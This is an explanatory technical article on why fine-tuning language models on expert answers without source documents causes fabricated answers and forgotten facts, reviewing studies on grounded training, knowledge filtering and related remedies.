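# Fine-tuning language models on expert answers grounded in supplied documents

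## Why expert answers can teach a model to make things up

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which developers adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts the text of a very large corpus well. This process also stores a good deal of factual information in the weights, so a pretrained model can name Paris as the capital of France without consulting a document. The information a model can state from its weights alone is called its parametric knowledge, or memory for short.

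A pretrained model predicts text but is not yet a useful assistant, so developers usually follow pretraining with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further to reproduce given answers to given prompts. Each training example, called a demonstration, consists of a prompt and a target answer. Companies that need a model for specialised work often have experts write the target answers, because they reasonably assume that better answers make a better model. However, training on an expert's answer can make the model worse even when the answer is entirely correct.

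In an invented example, a pump maker wants an assistant for its service technicians. One of its engineers is asked "What torque do the flange bolts of the Varda 210 take?" and writes "42 Nm" (newton metres). The answer is correct, but it comes from a manual that the company never published, so the model never saw it in pretraining. The demonstration is closed-book, meaning that the prompt contains no passage, only the question. The model therefore has to answer from memory, which doesn't contain the figure.

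The engineer could also have pasted the manual page into the prompt. This would have made the example a grounded demonstration, meaning that its prompt contains a passage that supports the target answer. Many assistants work in a similar way when deployed. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches passages relevant to a question and places them in the prompt before the model answers. A gold passage is one from which a reader can take or derive the correct answer. The page listing torques for the Varda 310 would be a distractor here, a passage that looks relevant but does not contain the answer.

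When a model answers from supplied passages, its answer can be judged by two standards. Factuality is agreement with the world, and faithfulness is agreement with the passages, whether or not they are true. Suppose the manual page has a misprint and gives 24 Nm instead of 42 Nm. A model that answers "24 Nm" is faithful to the page but wrong about the pump. If it answers "42 Nm" from memory, it is factual but unfaithful. Researchers call this disagreement between passage and memory a knowledge conflict. A model that has neither the page nor the memory and answers "38 Nm" meets neither standard. That answer is a fabrication, a specific claim stated as fact that nothing available to the model supports. Most papers call this "hallucination", a word they also use for several related things. The honest alternative is a refusal, an answer stating that the passages, or the model's knowledge, are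 insufficient.

### What the training signal rewards

Supervised fine-tuning lowers a loss, which for one demonstration is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the target answer, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. On the pump demonstration the loss falls whenever the model gives more probability to "42 Nm" after the question. The model can get there by storing the fact. It can also get a good part of the way by becoming more inclined, whenever a torque question comes up, to produce some crisp figure in a plausible range, with the unit attached and no hedge. That takes no knowledge of any pump, and nothing in the loss distinguishes it from learning the fact.

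The hypothesis is that thousands of such demonstrations train a model to answer with a specific figure whether or not its weights hold one. The engineer had a manual, but the training rewards the model for answering in the same way without it.

John Schulman, Leo Gao and others in the field proposed versions of this idea before anyone tested it carefully. A careful test is awkward to set up because it requires finding out which individual facts a model knows before fine-tuning starts.

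### Sorting the known from the unknown

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did this by asking a model each question 170 times. They built simple questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and put them to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They used ten different prompts for each question, each opening with four solved examples. For each prompt they collected one greedy answer (the model always takes the most probable token) and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. If the model never gave the right answer, they labelled the fact Unknown. They divided the remaining facts into HighlyKnown (the greedy answer is always right), MaybeKnown (the greedy answer is sometimes right) and WeaklyKnown (only sampled answers are ever right). About 36% of the questions were Unknown.

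They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts, and fine-tuned the model on each. Some runs stopped when accuracy on a development set peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data. Others ran for 50 passes, by which point the model reproduced every training answer. The test questions covered facts that were not in the training sets, so the model could have learned them only in pretraining. A drop in test accuracy therefore meant that the model was getting questions wrong that it used to get right.

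The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the Known ones. When development accuracy peaked, it had fitted most of the Known examples and only a small fraction of the Unknown. At that stage the Unknown examples did almost no harm: deleting them from the training set barely changed the result. The harm came later, as the model went on to learn them. A linear regression over all the runs gave

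$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

in percentage points, where the $N$s count the training examples of each sort that the model has fitted and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. Fitting an Unknown fact cost about as much as fitting a Known one gained.

The averages hide how bad the extreme case is. Gekhman and colleagues also trained on each category alone, and then tested on facts that had been HighlyKnown before fine-tuning:

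| Training set | Accuracy on HighlyKnown facts, early stop | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown only | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown only | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After training on answers that were all true, a model that had been close to perfect on these questions missed nearly half of them. Training on the locations of unfamiliar places also hurt answers to quite different kinds of questions, such as who founded a company, though the effect per example was smaller. Gekhman and colleagues took this spread as a sign that the model was learning the behaviour of giving answers without grounds.

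This result covers one model and one-phrase answers, and few people would fine-tune for 50 passes. Stopping early perhaps solves the problem for general instruction data. With expert data, though, a model stopped early keeps its old knowledge because it has mostly failed to learn the expert's new facts.

### What a model does with a question it has no answer to

The 2024 experiment concerns questions that the model could once answer. The pump maker's technicians will mostly ask about pumps and bolts that appear in no training data. Kang, Wallace and colleagues studied questions of this kind in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024).

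Their argument starts from the same loss. On a training example that the model knows nothing about, it cannot easily connect this question with this answer. What it can do is find the single spread of answers that does best across all the unfamiliar examples together:

$$P_{\text{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P(y)} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P(y), s_i)$$

Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples and $s_i$ is the target for example $i$. The guess doesn't depend on the question $x_i$, so Kang and colleagues call it a "blind guess". In supervised fine-tuning, it is the frequency distribution of the target answers in the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would default to this distribution when it was later given an unfamiliar question.

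They tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, by changing only the unfamiliar training examples. For multiple-choice questions, they trained one model on a set where the correct answers to the unfamiliar examples were spread evenly over A to D, and another on a set where half were B and half were C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second's moved towards half B and half C.

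Researchers trained three models on open-ended trivia questions. The first, trained only on true answers, gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it did so more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned to questions at random, and it refused questions it could have answered as often as those it could not. Since the second and third models were trained on the same number of refusals, the difference came from which questions the refusals were attached to.

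A variant with reinforcement learning, where the model receives a score for each answer it tries, gave the same result. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when a correct answer scored +2 and either a wrong answer or an abstention scored −3, but it abstained when abstaining carried no penalty.

If the pump maker's unfamiliar demonstrations all have confident torque figures as their targets, the model falls back on a confident figure when a torque question is unfamiliar, drawing it roughly from the range the engineers wrote. A technician who asks about a pump outside the training set gets 38 or 45 Nm, stated as confidently as the 42 Nm.

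Guessing of this kind is not confined to small models from 2023. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a "hallucination rate" of 59% at its maximum effort setting, and its cheaper sibling GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The name of the measure invites misreading. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define it as

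$$\frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

with $i$ incorrect answers, $p$ partially correct ones and $a$ abstentions. Correct answers do not enter at all. So Astra did not get 59% of the questions wrong; of those it failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59%, and on the others it abstained or got part of the way. The test is closed-book by design. The models get no documents and no tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if confident, since abstaining is better than being wrong.

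It is harder to tell how the rate is changing than how high it is. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. But the firm revised the question set in October, a change it announced with version 5 of its index (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so the 51% and the 59% can't be compared directly. The original 2025 results do show that a model that knows more doesn't necessarily guess less. GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model, answered 16% correctly and had a rate of 26%.

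None of this shows that expert demonstrations caused the guessing. Jackson and colleagues attribute much of it to benchmarks that give credit for lucky guesses and none for abstaining. The numbers also don't measure how the same models behave when given the right manual page.

### Why old facts go missing

The habit hypothesis fits a model's guesses on unfamiliar questions well. But Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, 2026) think it mostly does not explain why a model forgets what it knew.

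They first reproduced the 2024 result on small open models of the Qwen and Llama families. With 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts in training, accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% within the first two passes through the data, then fell by about 15 points as the models learned the unknown facts. Without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed level. They then compared three explanations. If fine-tuning teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows the answer, any unknown fact should do similar harm. If the weights lack the capacity for more facts, harm should grow with the number of new facts, whatever their subject. If new facts interfere with similar old ones, harm should depend on how similar they are.

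To separate these, they invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers like "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Training on a million places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points. With random identifiers, the loss stayed between 0 and 4 points at every size they tried, up to a million. Names of intermediate likeness caused intermediate losses. At 10,000 facts, the losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, and they were larger the more closely the untrained model's internal representations of the names resembled those of real cities.

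Their explanation treats the model's memory as a store that pairs a vector for each subject (its key, $k$) with a direction for each answer ($u$). Learning that new subject $j$ has answer $a_j$ changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\rangle \cdot \langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u_j$ the average answer direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece pushes Milan towards Greece as well, because the keys of Bergadena and Milan lie close together. The same lesson about Loc_fcfb46ee pushes just as hard, but there is almost nothing nearby for it to push. Each single push is small. They add up over thousands of facts, and an old fact is lost once some competitor overtakes its answer.

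This is strong evidence against the habit being the reason old facts disappear. It doesn't affect Kang and colleagues' finding, because the experiment with invented places measured the loss of known facts. A model that still places Milan in Italy may well make up a country for a place that wasn't in its training data. Forgetting known facts and making up unknown ones probably need separate names, and closed-book expert data risks both. The Varda 210 has a name and bolts like those of other pumps, so if the account carries over to such data, the facts most at risk are those the model already knew about similar machines.

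Kaplan and colleagues also reduced the forgetting with self-distillation, which adds a term to the training loss that penalises the model for departing from the output probabilities of an earlier snapshot of itself. This cut the forgetting of known facts from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied the same forgetting by varying the training data. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major, and taught the model about 2,000 of them through extra pretraining. This let them control exactly which facts were new during fine-tuning. When every fine-tuning question about one attribute, such as the major, concerned unknown people, accuracy on that attribute for known people fell by more than half.

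The same amount of unknown material did far more damage when the training set contained no known examples of the same attribute. This can easily happen with expert data. For example, if all the torque figures come from unpublished manuals, none of them will be familiar to the model. Dang and colleagues also found that the errors spread mainly between questions with similar wording, and less between those with similar meaning. Several hundred torque questions will tend to share one sentence pattern.

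One remedy, KnownPatch, is to put a small batch of known facts at the very end of training. When these facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy was close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and well above that of a model trained on the same examples in shuffled order. Even 5% helped. The patch also worked for attributes its facts did not cover, so it does more than refresh those facts.

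Why it works is less settled. Dang and colleagues point to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the tokens of its input. As the share of unknown facts rose, the model gave less weight to the person's name in the question and made more errors. A penalty that held the attention outputs in place reduced the errors. But Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, looked for a similar disturbance in small models they had trained from scratch on invented biographies, and found that attention patterns barely changed while the old knowledge collapsed. They also reproduced the collapse in a toy network with no attention. They attribute it to the feed-forward layers, which seem to store the network's facts. Kaplan and colleagues' freezing experiments support this explanation. Training only the feed-forward layers caused about as much forgetting as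 training everything, while training only attention caused little forgetting but taught the model almost none of the new facts. So the drop in attention to names may be more of a symptom than a cause.

Stopping fine-tuning early may not protect what a model already knows. In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, old knowledge collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new people. Gekhman and colleagues saw a gentler start, possibly because Zucchet and colleagues used tiny models and fine-tuning data that contained nobody familiar. A company that fine-tunes only on its own manuals would also be training mostly on unfamiliar facts.

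### The dilemma, and three ways out

This leaves whoever writes the target answers with a dilemma. "42 Nm" is true, and it is what the company hired the engineer to supply, but as a closed-book target it goes beyond what the model knows. The engineer could write only what the model's existing knowledge supports, such as "tighten the flange bolts to the maker's specification". That is safe to train on but doesn't help a technician who needs the torque value. Self-distillation and KnownPatch reduce the problem because they let the model learn the 42 Nm figure with less damage to its older knowledge. Neither method gives the model the torque for a pump that the engineers never covered, and their reported results concern known facts, so they don't show whether the model would still invent one.

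There are three ways to avoid this problem. The first is to train the model only on facts it already knows, which means not using demonstrations to teach it expert content. The second is to make refusal the target when the model doesn't know the answer. The third is to keep "42 Nm" as the target and include the manual page in the prompt.

Supplying the document changes what the model learns from the loss. When the page is in the input, the model should already give "42" a high probability before any fine-tuning, because pretrained models are good at continuing text consistently with their input. Fine-tuning then puts little pressure on the model to store the figure in its weights, so it does little to disturb the facts stored nearby. Guessing a typical torque figure also stops being the best strategy, because reading the page predicts the target far better. The model still has to learn to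 find the right line on a page and report it, and that skill carries over to the page for the Varda 310.

That argument is based on mechanism, because every fine-tuning experiment described so far was closed-book. Those experiments establish the problem but provide little direct evidence that supplying the document fixes it. Supplying the document also shifts the risk to the quality of the passage and how the model uses it. The model may ignore the passage and answer from memory, take its figure from the page for the wrong pump, or still make up 42 when the search returns nothing useful.

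## Deciding which demonstrations to ground in documents

Adding the manual page to the prompt changes the probability the model assigns to the engineer's answer before any training, while the answer stays the same. This affects training because fine-tuning corrects a model in proportion to how far its prediction is from the target.

### What the passage does to the loss

Write $q$ for the question, $d$ for the passage and $y$ for the target answer. The closed-book and grounded losses are

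$$L_{\text{closed}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}), \qquad L_{\text{grounded}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid q, d, y_{<t})$$

Both sums run over the same answer tokens. The passage appears only as a condition, so the model gets no credit for predicting it.

At each position the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts these scores into probabilities. If $z_y$ is the logit of the correct token and $p_y$ its probability, then

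$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1$$

so the push on the correct token is as large as the probability it still lacks. Suppose the model gives "42" a probability of 0.001 when it sees only the question, and 0.9 when it also sees the page. These two probabilities are an illustration and not a measurement, but the rest of the table follows from them.

| | Closed-book | Grounded |
|---|---|---|
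| Probability of "42" before training | 0.001 | 0.9 |
| Loss on the token | 6.9 | 0.105 |
| Gradient on its logit | about −1 | −0.1 |
| Rise in log-odds needed to reach 0.99 | 11.5 | 2.4 |

The gradient describes only the first step. The last row gives the total distance the model has to move, which is nearly five times as large for the closed-book model.

The memory account of Kaplan and colleagues leads to a similar estimate. Their formula scales each change to the store by $u_a - \bar u$, the gap between the correct answer's direction and the average predicted direction. That gap equals $(1-p_a)$ times the distance from the correct answer to the average of its competitors, so the first change is about a tenth as large at a probability of 0.9 as at 0.001. This estimate goes somewhat beyond what the formula describes, which is looking up a short subject such as a place name. A prompt containing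 a whole page would produce a different key.

Their experiments do support the idea that training does less damage when the model has less to store, since the model lost old facts only when the training set contained unknown ones. Known facts are relevantly similar to grounded ones because in both cases the answer is probable before training begins.

Training only the attention layers preserved the old facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones, so the method is useless for closed-book expert data. It might be a good tradeoff for grounded data, where the passage supplies the facts and the model only has to learn the task. This is a guess, because Kaplan and colleagues did not train with passages. They did try attention-only training on 15,000 ordinary instructions, and it lowered answer quality somewhat. A judge model preferred its answers 47.2% of the time, compared with 50.5%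 after full fine-tuning.

All of this depends on the model assigning the answer a probability near 0.9, which requires two things. First, the passage has to support the answer. If someone attaches the page for the Varda 310, which gives 38 Nm, the model will put most of its probability on "38", the loss on "42" may well exceed 6.9, and the demonstration will train the model to disregard the supplied page. Second, the model has to be able to read the passage. If a torque table lost its columns when the PDF was converted to plain text, it still contains the right number, but the model can't match that number to the right pump.

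It also follows that grounding applies to each claim separately. If the engineer writes "42 Nm, and check again after 50 hours", and the page gives only the torque, the advice about 50 hours is closed-book even though the prompt contains a passage. Computing each target's loss with and without its passage before training would expose many such cases, because the loss on the unsupported tokens stays high either way.

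### Answers written from documents that the model never sees

Many training sets come from people or systems that looked things up, wrote a good answer, and saved only the question and answer. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested what this does to a model in *FLAME*. They trained Llama 2 7B to write short biographies, using 500 people for training and 183 others for testing. The pretrained model wrote one set of training biographies from memory and another with retrieved passages in its prompt. In both cases, the training prompt contained no passages.

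Their measure, FActScore, breaks a biography into single facts and gives the percentage that Wikipedia supports. They tried both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favour one answer in a pair over the other.

| Llama 2 7B | FActScore | Correct facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained, with retrieved passages in the prompt | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
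| Fine-tuned on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on retrieval-written biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, the more factual one preferred | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, retrieval-written preferred to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The retrieval-written biographies were much more accurate than the model's own, but the model ended up less accurate when trained on them than when trained on its own. With supervised fine-tuning the difference is only 2.2 points, which is weak evidence from one small model. The preference result is hard to dismiss because wrong facts rose by about half compared with the model fine-tuned on the same retrieval-written text, and correct facts fell slightly.

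Lin and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar information in the text written with retrieval. Preference training probably makes it worse because it rewards whatever distinguishes the preferred answer, including details taken from the passages. A model without the passages can match that amount of detail only by making up the content.

The model with the best score in the table was not fine-tuned and had the passages in its prompt. However, Lin and colleagues never trained a model with the passages left in. Their pilot shows that discarding the documents hurts performance, but evidence that training with them improves it has to come from other studies.

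### The same data with and without passages

The most direct evidence on keeping the documents in training comes from Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*. They took 29,000 instructions and answers from the training data of Self-RAG, an earlier retrieval method, where each answer comes with relevant passages. They fine-tuned two copies of each base model on these, one with the passages (the grounded model) and one without (the closed-book model). They then tested both copies on 11 question-answering datasets, giving each copy relevant passages.

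| Base model | Closed-book, average | Grounded, average | Closed-book, NQ-Conflict | Grounded, NQ-Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

The average gain is 5.5 points, with by far the largest gain on NQ-Conflict, where the passages contradict what the model probably learned in training. Lee and colleagues group this dataset with CORG, which tests passages full of confusingly related facts, and report a gain of 8.6 points on the pair. The gain is about 15 points on NQ-Conflict but only 2 on CORG. So the grounded models mainly got better at using the passage when it conflicts with their training, and improved little at handling confusing passages.

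Llama 2's score fell by almost 10 points on T-REx, a dataset of simple factual relations, and Qwen's fell by almost 6 on HotpotQA, where the answer requires combining passages. The average advantage did not shrink with model size, at least up to 32 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters using LoRA, which uses fewer resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The grounded versions scored about 5 points higher at both sizes. On seven tests of general language ability, the grounded and closed-book versions of Llama 3.1 scored within half a point of each other.

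The passages helped only when the loss skipped their tokens, as in the formula above. When Lee and colleagues placed the passage in the prompt and skipped its tokens, Llama 3.1 averaged 61.2. When they included those tokens in the loss, it averaged 50.3, below the closed-book model's 57.7. Including them turns the document itself into closed-book training material, which grounding was supposed to avoid. The passage's position mattered much less. The model averaged 61.5 when the passage came directly before the answer sentence it supports, as in their main experiments.

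Training on the passage tokens gave worse results than skipping them in both versions of the work, but the size of the penalty is less certain. With the passage placed next to the answer and included in the loss, scores average 55.9 in the 2026 paper and 59.2 in an earlier version, *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025).

#### What changed inside the models

To find the source of the gain, Lee and colleagues recorded which part of the input received the most attention for each token the models generated on Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries. The passage received the most attention for 23.6% of tokens in the closed-book model and 60.6% in the grounded model. The model's own earlier output received the most for 51.1% of tokens in the closed-book model and 31.7% in the grounded model.

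They also ran the same questions with and without a passage and compared the internal activations, which should be nearly identical if the passage makes no difference to the model. The average cosine similarity was 0.83 in the closed-book model and 0.55 in the grounded one, where it fell to about 0.3 in the earliest layers. Neither measurement proves that the passage determined the answer, since a model can attend to a passage and still misread it, but the two agree with each other and with the NQ-Conflict scores.

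The experiment most relevant to the argument about loss used false facts. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the 29,000 training answers to contradict the models' existing knowledge and write a fake reference passage to support each one. They then trained four models, one for each combination of true or false facts and grounded or closed-book training, and tested them on fill-in-the-blank questions drawn from 1,000 of the examples.

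The closed-book model trained on false facts memorised them well and lost much of the corresponding true knowledge, while the grounded model trained on the same false facts memorised fewer of them and kept more of the true knowledge. The grounded models were also more accurate whenever a passage was available at test time, whether it was true or false.

The loss comparison predicts this result. A false fact is an extreme case of a fact the model could not have known, and the model stored less of it when the passage was supplied. However, the questions were about the same facts that the training data contradicted, so the experiment measures overwriting. It provides no evidence about the damage Gekhman and colleagues found to facts that appeared nowhere in the training set.

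#### When there is no passage

When Lee and colleagues withheld the passages at test time, the grounded models did worse than the closed-book ones. The 2025 version attributed this to gradual forgetting of knowledge that training no longer exercised, while the 2026 paper puts more emphasis on a shift in what the model relies on. The difference matters in practice because a model that has stopped using knowledge it still has might be easier to repair than one that has lost it. The results don't show which of the two happened.

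One compromise is to mix grounded and ungrounded demonstrations. Lee and colleagues kept the total number fixed and grounded 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of them. More grounding generally improved the model's answers when it was given passages and slightly worsened them when it wasn't, and grounding half of the demonstrations gave the best balance.

Keeping two separate models worked a little better. Questions that came with a passage went to the grounded model, and the rest went to the closed-book model. Over nine datasets, tested with and without passages, routing averaged 56.7, compared with 55.6 for the best single mixed model. The nine exclude NQ-Conflict and CORG, whose answers a model can't be expected to know without the passage. With LoRA, the averages were 54.5 for routing, 53.0 for the mixture, 52.9 for the grounded model alone and 50.2 for the closed-book model alone. A gain of 1.1 points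 hardly justifies serving two full models, but two LoRA adapters on one base model add little enough overhead that 1.5 points might be worth it.

### What remains untested

Lee and colleagues measured accuracy mostly by checking whether the correct answer appeared somewhere in the response, so a response with the right torque and three invented maintenance intervals would get full marks. Their tests without passages don't measure invention either, because a wrong answer and a refusal score the same. The study therefore shows that grounded training makes a model better at using relevant passages, but not whether it makes the model invent less when it has none.

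The result closest to a count of fabrications comes from a test with pictures. Lee and colleagues built image-describing models on top of their language models and tested them on AMBER, a benchmark for invented content. The score for objects that are not in the picture fell from 9.3 to 7.3 for Llama 2, from 9.1 to 8.6 for Llama 3.1 and from 8.5 to 7.2 for Qwen. This is encouraging, but a second AMBER measure moved in one direction for Llama 2 and in the opposite direction for Llama 3.1 and Qwen.

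Their main training data also consisted largely of facts that the models already knew, whereas expert data consists largely of facts they don't know. No published study appears to repeat Gekhman and colleagues' split between known and unknown facts with passages in the prompts. Such a study would train two copies of a model on the same unknown facts, one with a gold passage in each prompt and the other closed-book, then test both without passages on facts they knew before fine-tuning. It should also test them on facts that were never in their training data and count how often they invent an answer.

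The sorting would not be difficult. *Divide-Then-Align* (2025) describes a way to classify questions by whether the model knows the answer and whether the passages contain it. A question counts as known if the model answers it correctly often enough over several attempts without passages. GPT-4o judges whether the passages state or imply the answer.

In the 2025 version of their work, Lee and colleagues grounded three training sets in passages: the original set, one with false facts, and one with new facts about invented entities that could not have been in any model's earlier training data. The three resulting models averaged 59.2, 53.6 and 49.1, respectively, when tested with passages on the usual 11 datasets. The 59.2 matches the grounded Llama 2 model's score. If all three are Llama 2 models, grounded training on entirely new facts did worse than closed-book training on the original data,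 which gave 52.9.

This result suggests that expert data that is new to the model does a poor job of teaching it to read, even with the passage attached. But the new-fact set was synthetic and may have differed from the original in variety and style as much as in novelty, which could also explain the result. The 2026 paper reports the four-model experiment with false facts instead, so nobody has followed up on the question. Until someone does, it seems prudent to include a good share of ordinary grounded examples alongside the expert ones.

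### Cutting the answer down to what the model knows

The main alternative to adding a document is to remove from the target whatever the model doesn't know. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared several ways of doing this, and they state the goal in a form that covers grounding too. Let $\mathcal{C}(R \mid P)$ be the claims in a response $R$ that the prompt $P$ does not already supply, and $\mathcal{K}(M)$ the knowledge of the base model. A training example is aligned with the model's knowledge if

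$$\mathcal{C}(R \mid P) \subseteq \mathcal{K}(M)$$

One way to make this true for the Varda 210 is to shorten $R$ until it no longer contains "42 Nm". The other is to add the manual page to $P$, so that the model no longer needs to have learned that figure. Becker and colleagues studied the first approach.

They worked with 3,468 prompts and human-written answers from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced collection, and fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on different versions of the answers. Two of the versions are their own:

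- Evidence Rewrite starts from an answer that the base model itself produced. A pipeline splits it into claims, checks each against Wikipedia, and has another model write a new answer from the claims that passed.
- Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer. For each factual claim, a stronger model writes five questions, and the base model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get one that contradicts it. The stronger model then rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

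They compared these with ordinary fine-tuning, with the FLAME recipe of training on the model's own answers to factual prompts, and with UNIT-cut, which deletes claims with high uncertainty, as estimated from the model's token probabilities. In the tests, the models described 500 varied entities (WildHalu) and wrote biographies of 500 people (Bios), without documents. "Supported" is the percentage of claims backed by outside evidence, and "true claims" is the total number of those claims.

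| Training targets | WildHalu: supported | True claims | Refusals | Bios: supported | True claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers, unchanged | 76.6% | 8,059 | 2 | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 7,882 | 6 | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| UNIT-cut | 81.2% | 8,111 | 0 | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 7,842 | 1 | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 6,157 | 55 | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

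Recall Rewrite made the model's claims the most reliable, partly by reducing the number of claims it made. On biographies, the model refused requests for half the people and produced about half as many true claims as it did with ordinary fine-tuning. Its FActScore there was 76.4, against 34.1 for ordinary fine-tuning, but the score is so high mainly because the measure treats every refusal as fully correct. Evidence Rewrite scored 39.9. Recall Rewrite is still the better model for a user who wants few errors and doesn't mind a short answer. UNIT-cut gives a smaller improvement but loses almost no true claims, and it beats Evidence Rewrite on both tests. FLAME did not help in this setting, perhaps because a 4-billion-parameter model's own answers contain many errors.

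Becker and colleagues then varied the share of known claims in the targets, keeping the prompts and the number of refusals fixed. When all the factual claims in the targets were known, 51.8% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported. The figure was 39.5% when half were known and 39.1% when none were. Having half the claims unknown did almost as much harm as having all of them unknown, so partial filtering seems to bring little benefit. The answers in the all-known set were somewhat longer, however, which may have affected the comparison.

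Every version of the training set in this experiment contained the same 302 refusals, yet the model refused for 214 people when the other targets stayed within its knowledge, for 13 when half the claims in those targets were outside it, and for 4 when all were. Refusal examples seem to have little effect if the other examples train the model to make claims outside its knowledge. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that it matters which questions are paired with refusals.

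For expert data, though, Recall Rewrite has the drawback of removing correct claims that the base model doesn't reliably produce. It removed the statement that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe, because the base model answered 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of mass and energy together. Nine of ten answers gave 1596 as the year Warsaw became a capital, but three of them named the wrong city, so it removed that claim too. About a fifth of the removed claims had no answer contradicting them. These errors are tolerable in general instruction data, where Recall Rewrite still kept 79% of the factual claims. But the base model can't supply the pump maker's unpublished torques, so the better the method works, the more of the engineers' contribution it deletes, and the Varda 210 demonstration would become a refusal.

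Dang and colleagues' KnownPatch keeps all of the engineers' work, but it also leaves claims the model doesn't know in the training targets, which can still teach the model to guess.

Nobody has compared grounding and restriction on the same expert data. Even with such a comparison, they would be hard to rank because they prepare a model for different situations. Training with Recall Rewrite makes a model more careful when it answers from memory alone, while training on grounded demonstrations makes it better at using a supplied document.

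### Choosing by what the model will have in use

The choice therefore depends mostly on whether documents will be in the prompt when people use the model.

If the model will have documents when it is used, as in an assistant that searches a company's manuals, every demonstration whose answer depends on those documents should be grounded in them. The expert's answer should stay complete, except that any claim the passage doesn't support needs a second passage or has to be removed. General-knowledge questions, such as why a pump makes noise when air gets into the intake, can stay closed-book if the base model answers them correctly several times in a row.

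If the model will have to work without documents, grounding trains a skill it won't be able to use and may weaken the memory it depends on. It is better to limit the target answers to what the model can already produce from memory, and to accept shorter answers and more refusals. UNIT-cut does this less strictly than Recall Rewrite. Fine-tuning is a poor way to teach such a model unpublished torque figures, so a company that needs them would do better to add a search system. Becker and colleagues also consider retrieval or further pretraining a better way to supply new knowledge.

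Many assistants will face both situations, and a mixture of about half grounded and half closed-book demonstrations is a reasonable start for them, with the closed-book half limited to facts the model already knows. Training two adapters and routing questions between them may do slightly better. But the routing rule that Lee and colleagues tested depends only on whether a passage is present, and the passages in their tests were relevant. If a search system always returns its five best matches, this rule will send every question to the grounded model, even when none of the five is relevant.

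## Building a grounded training set step by step

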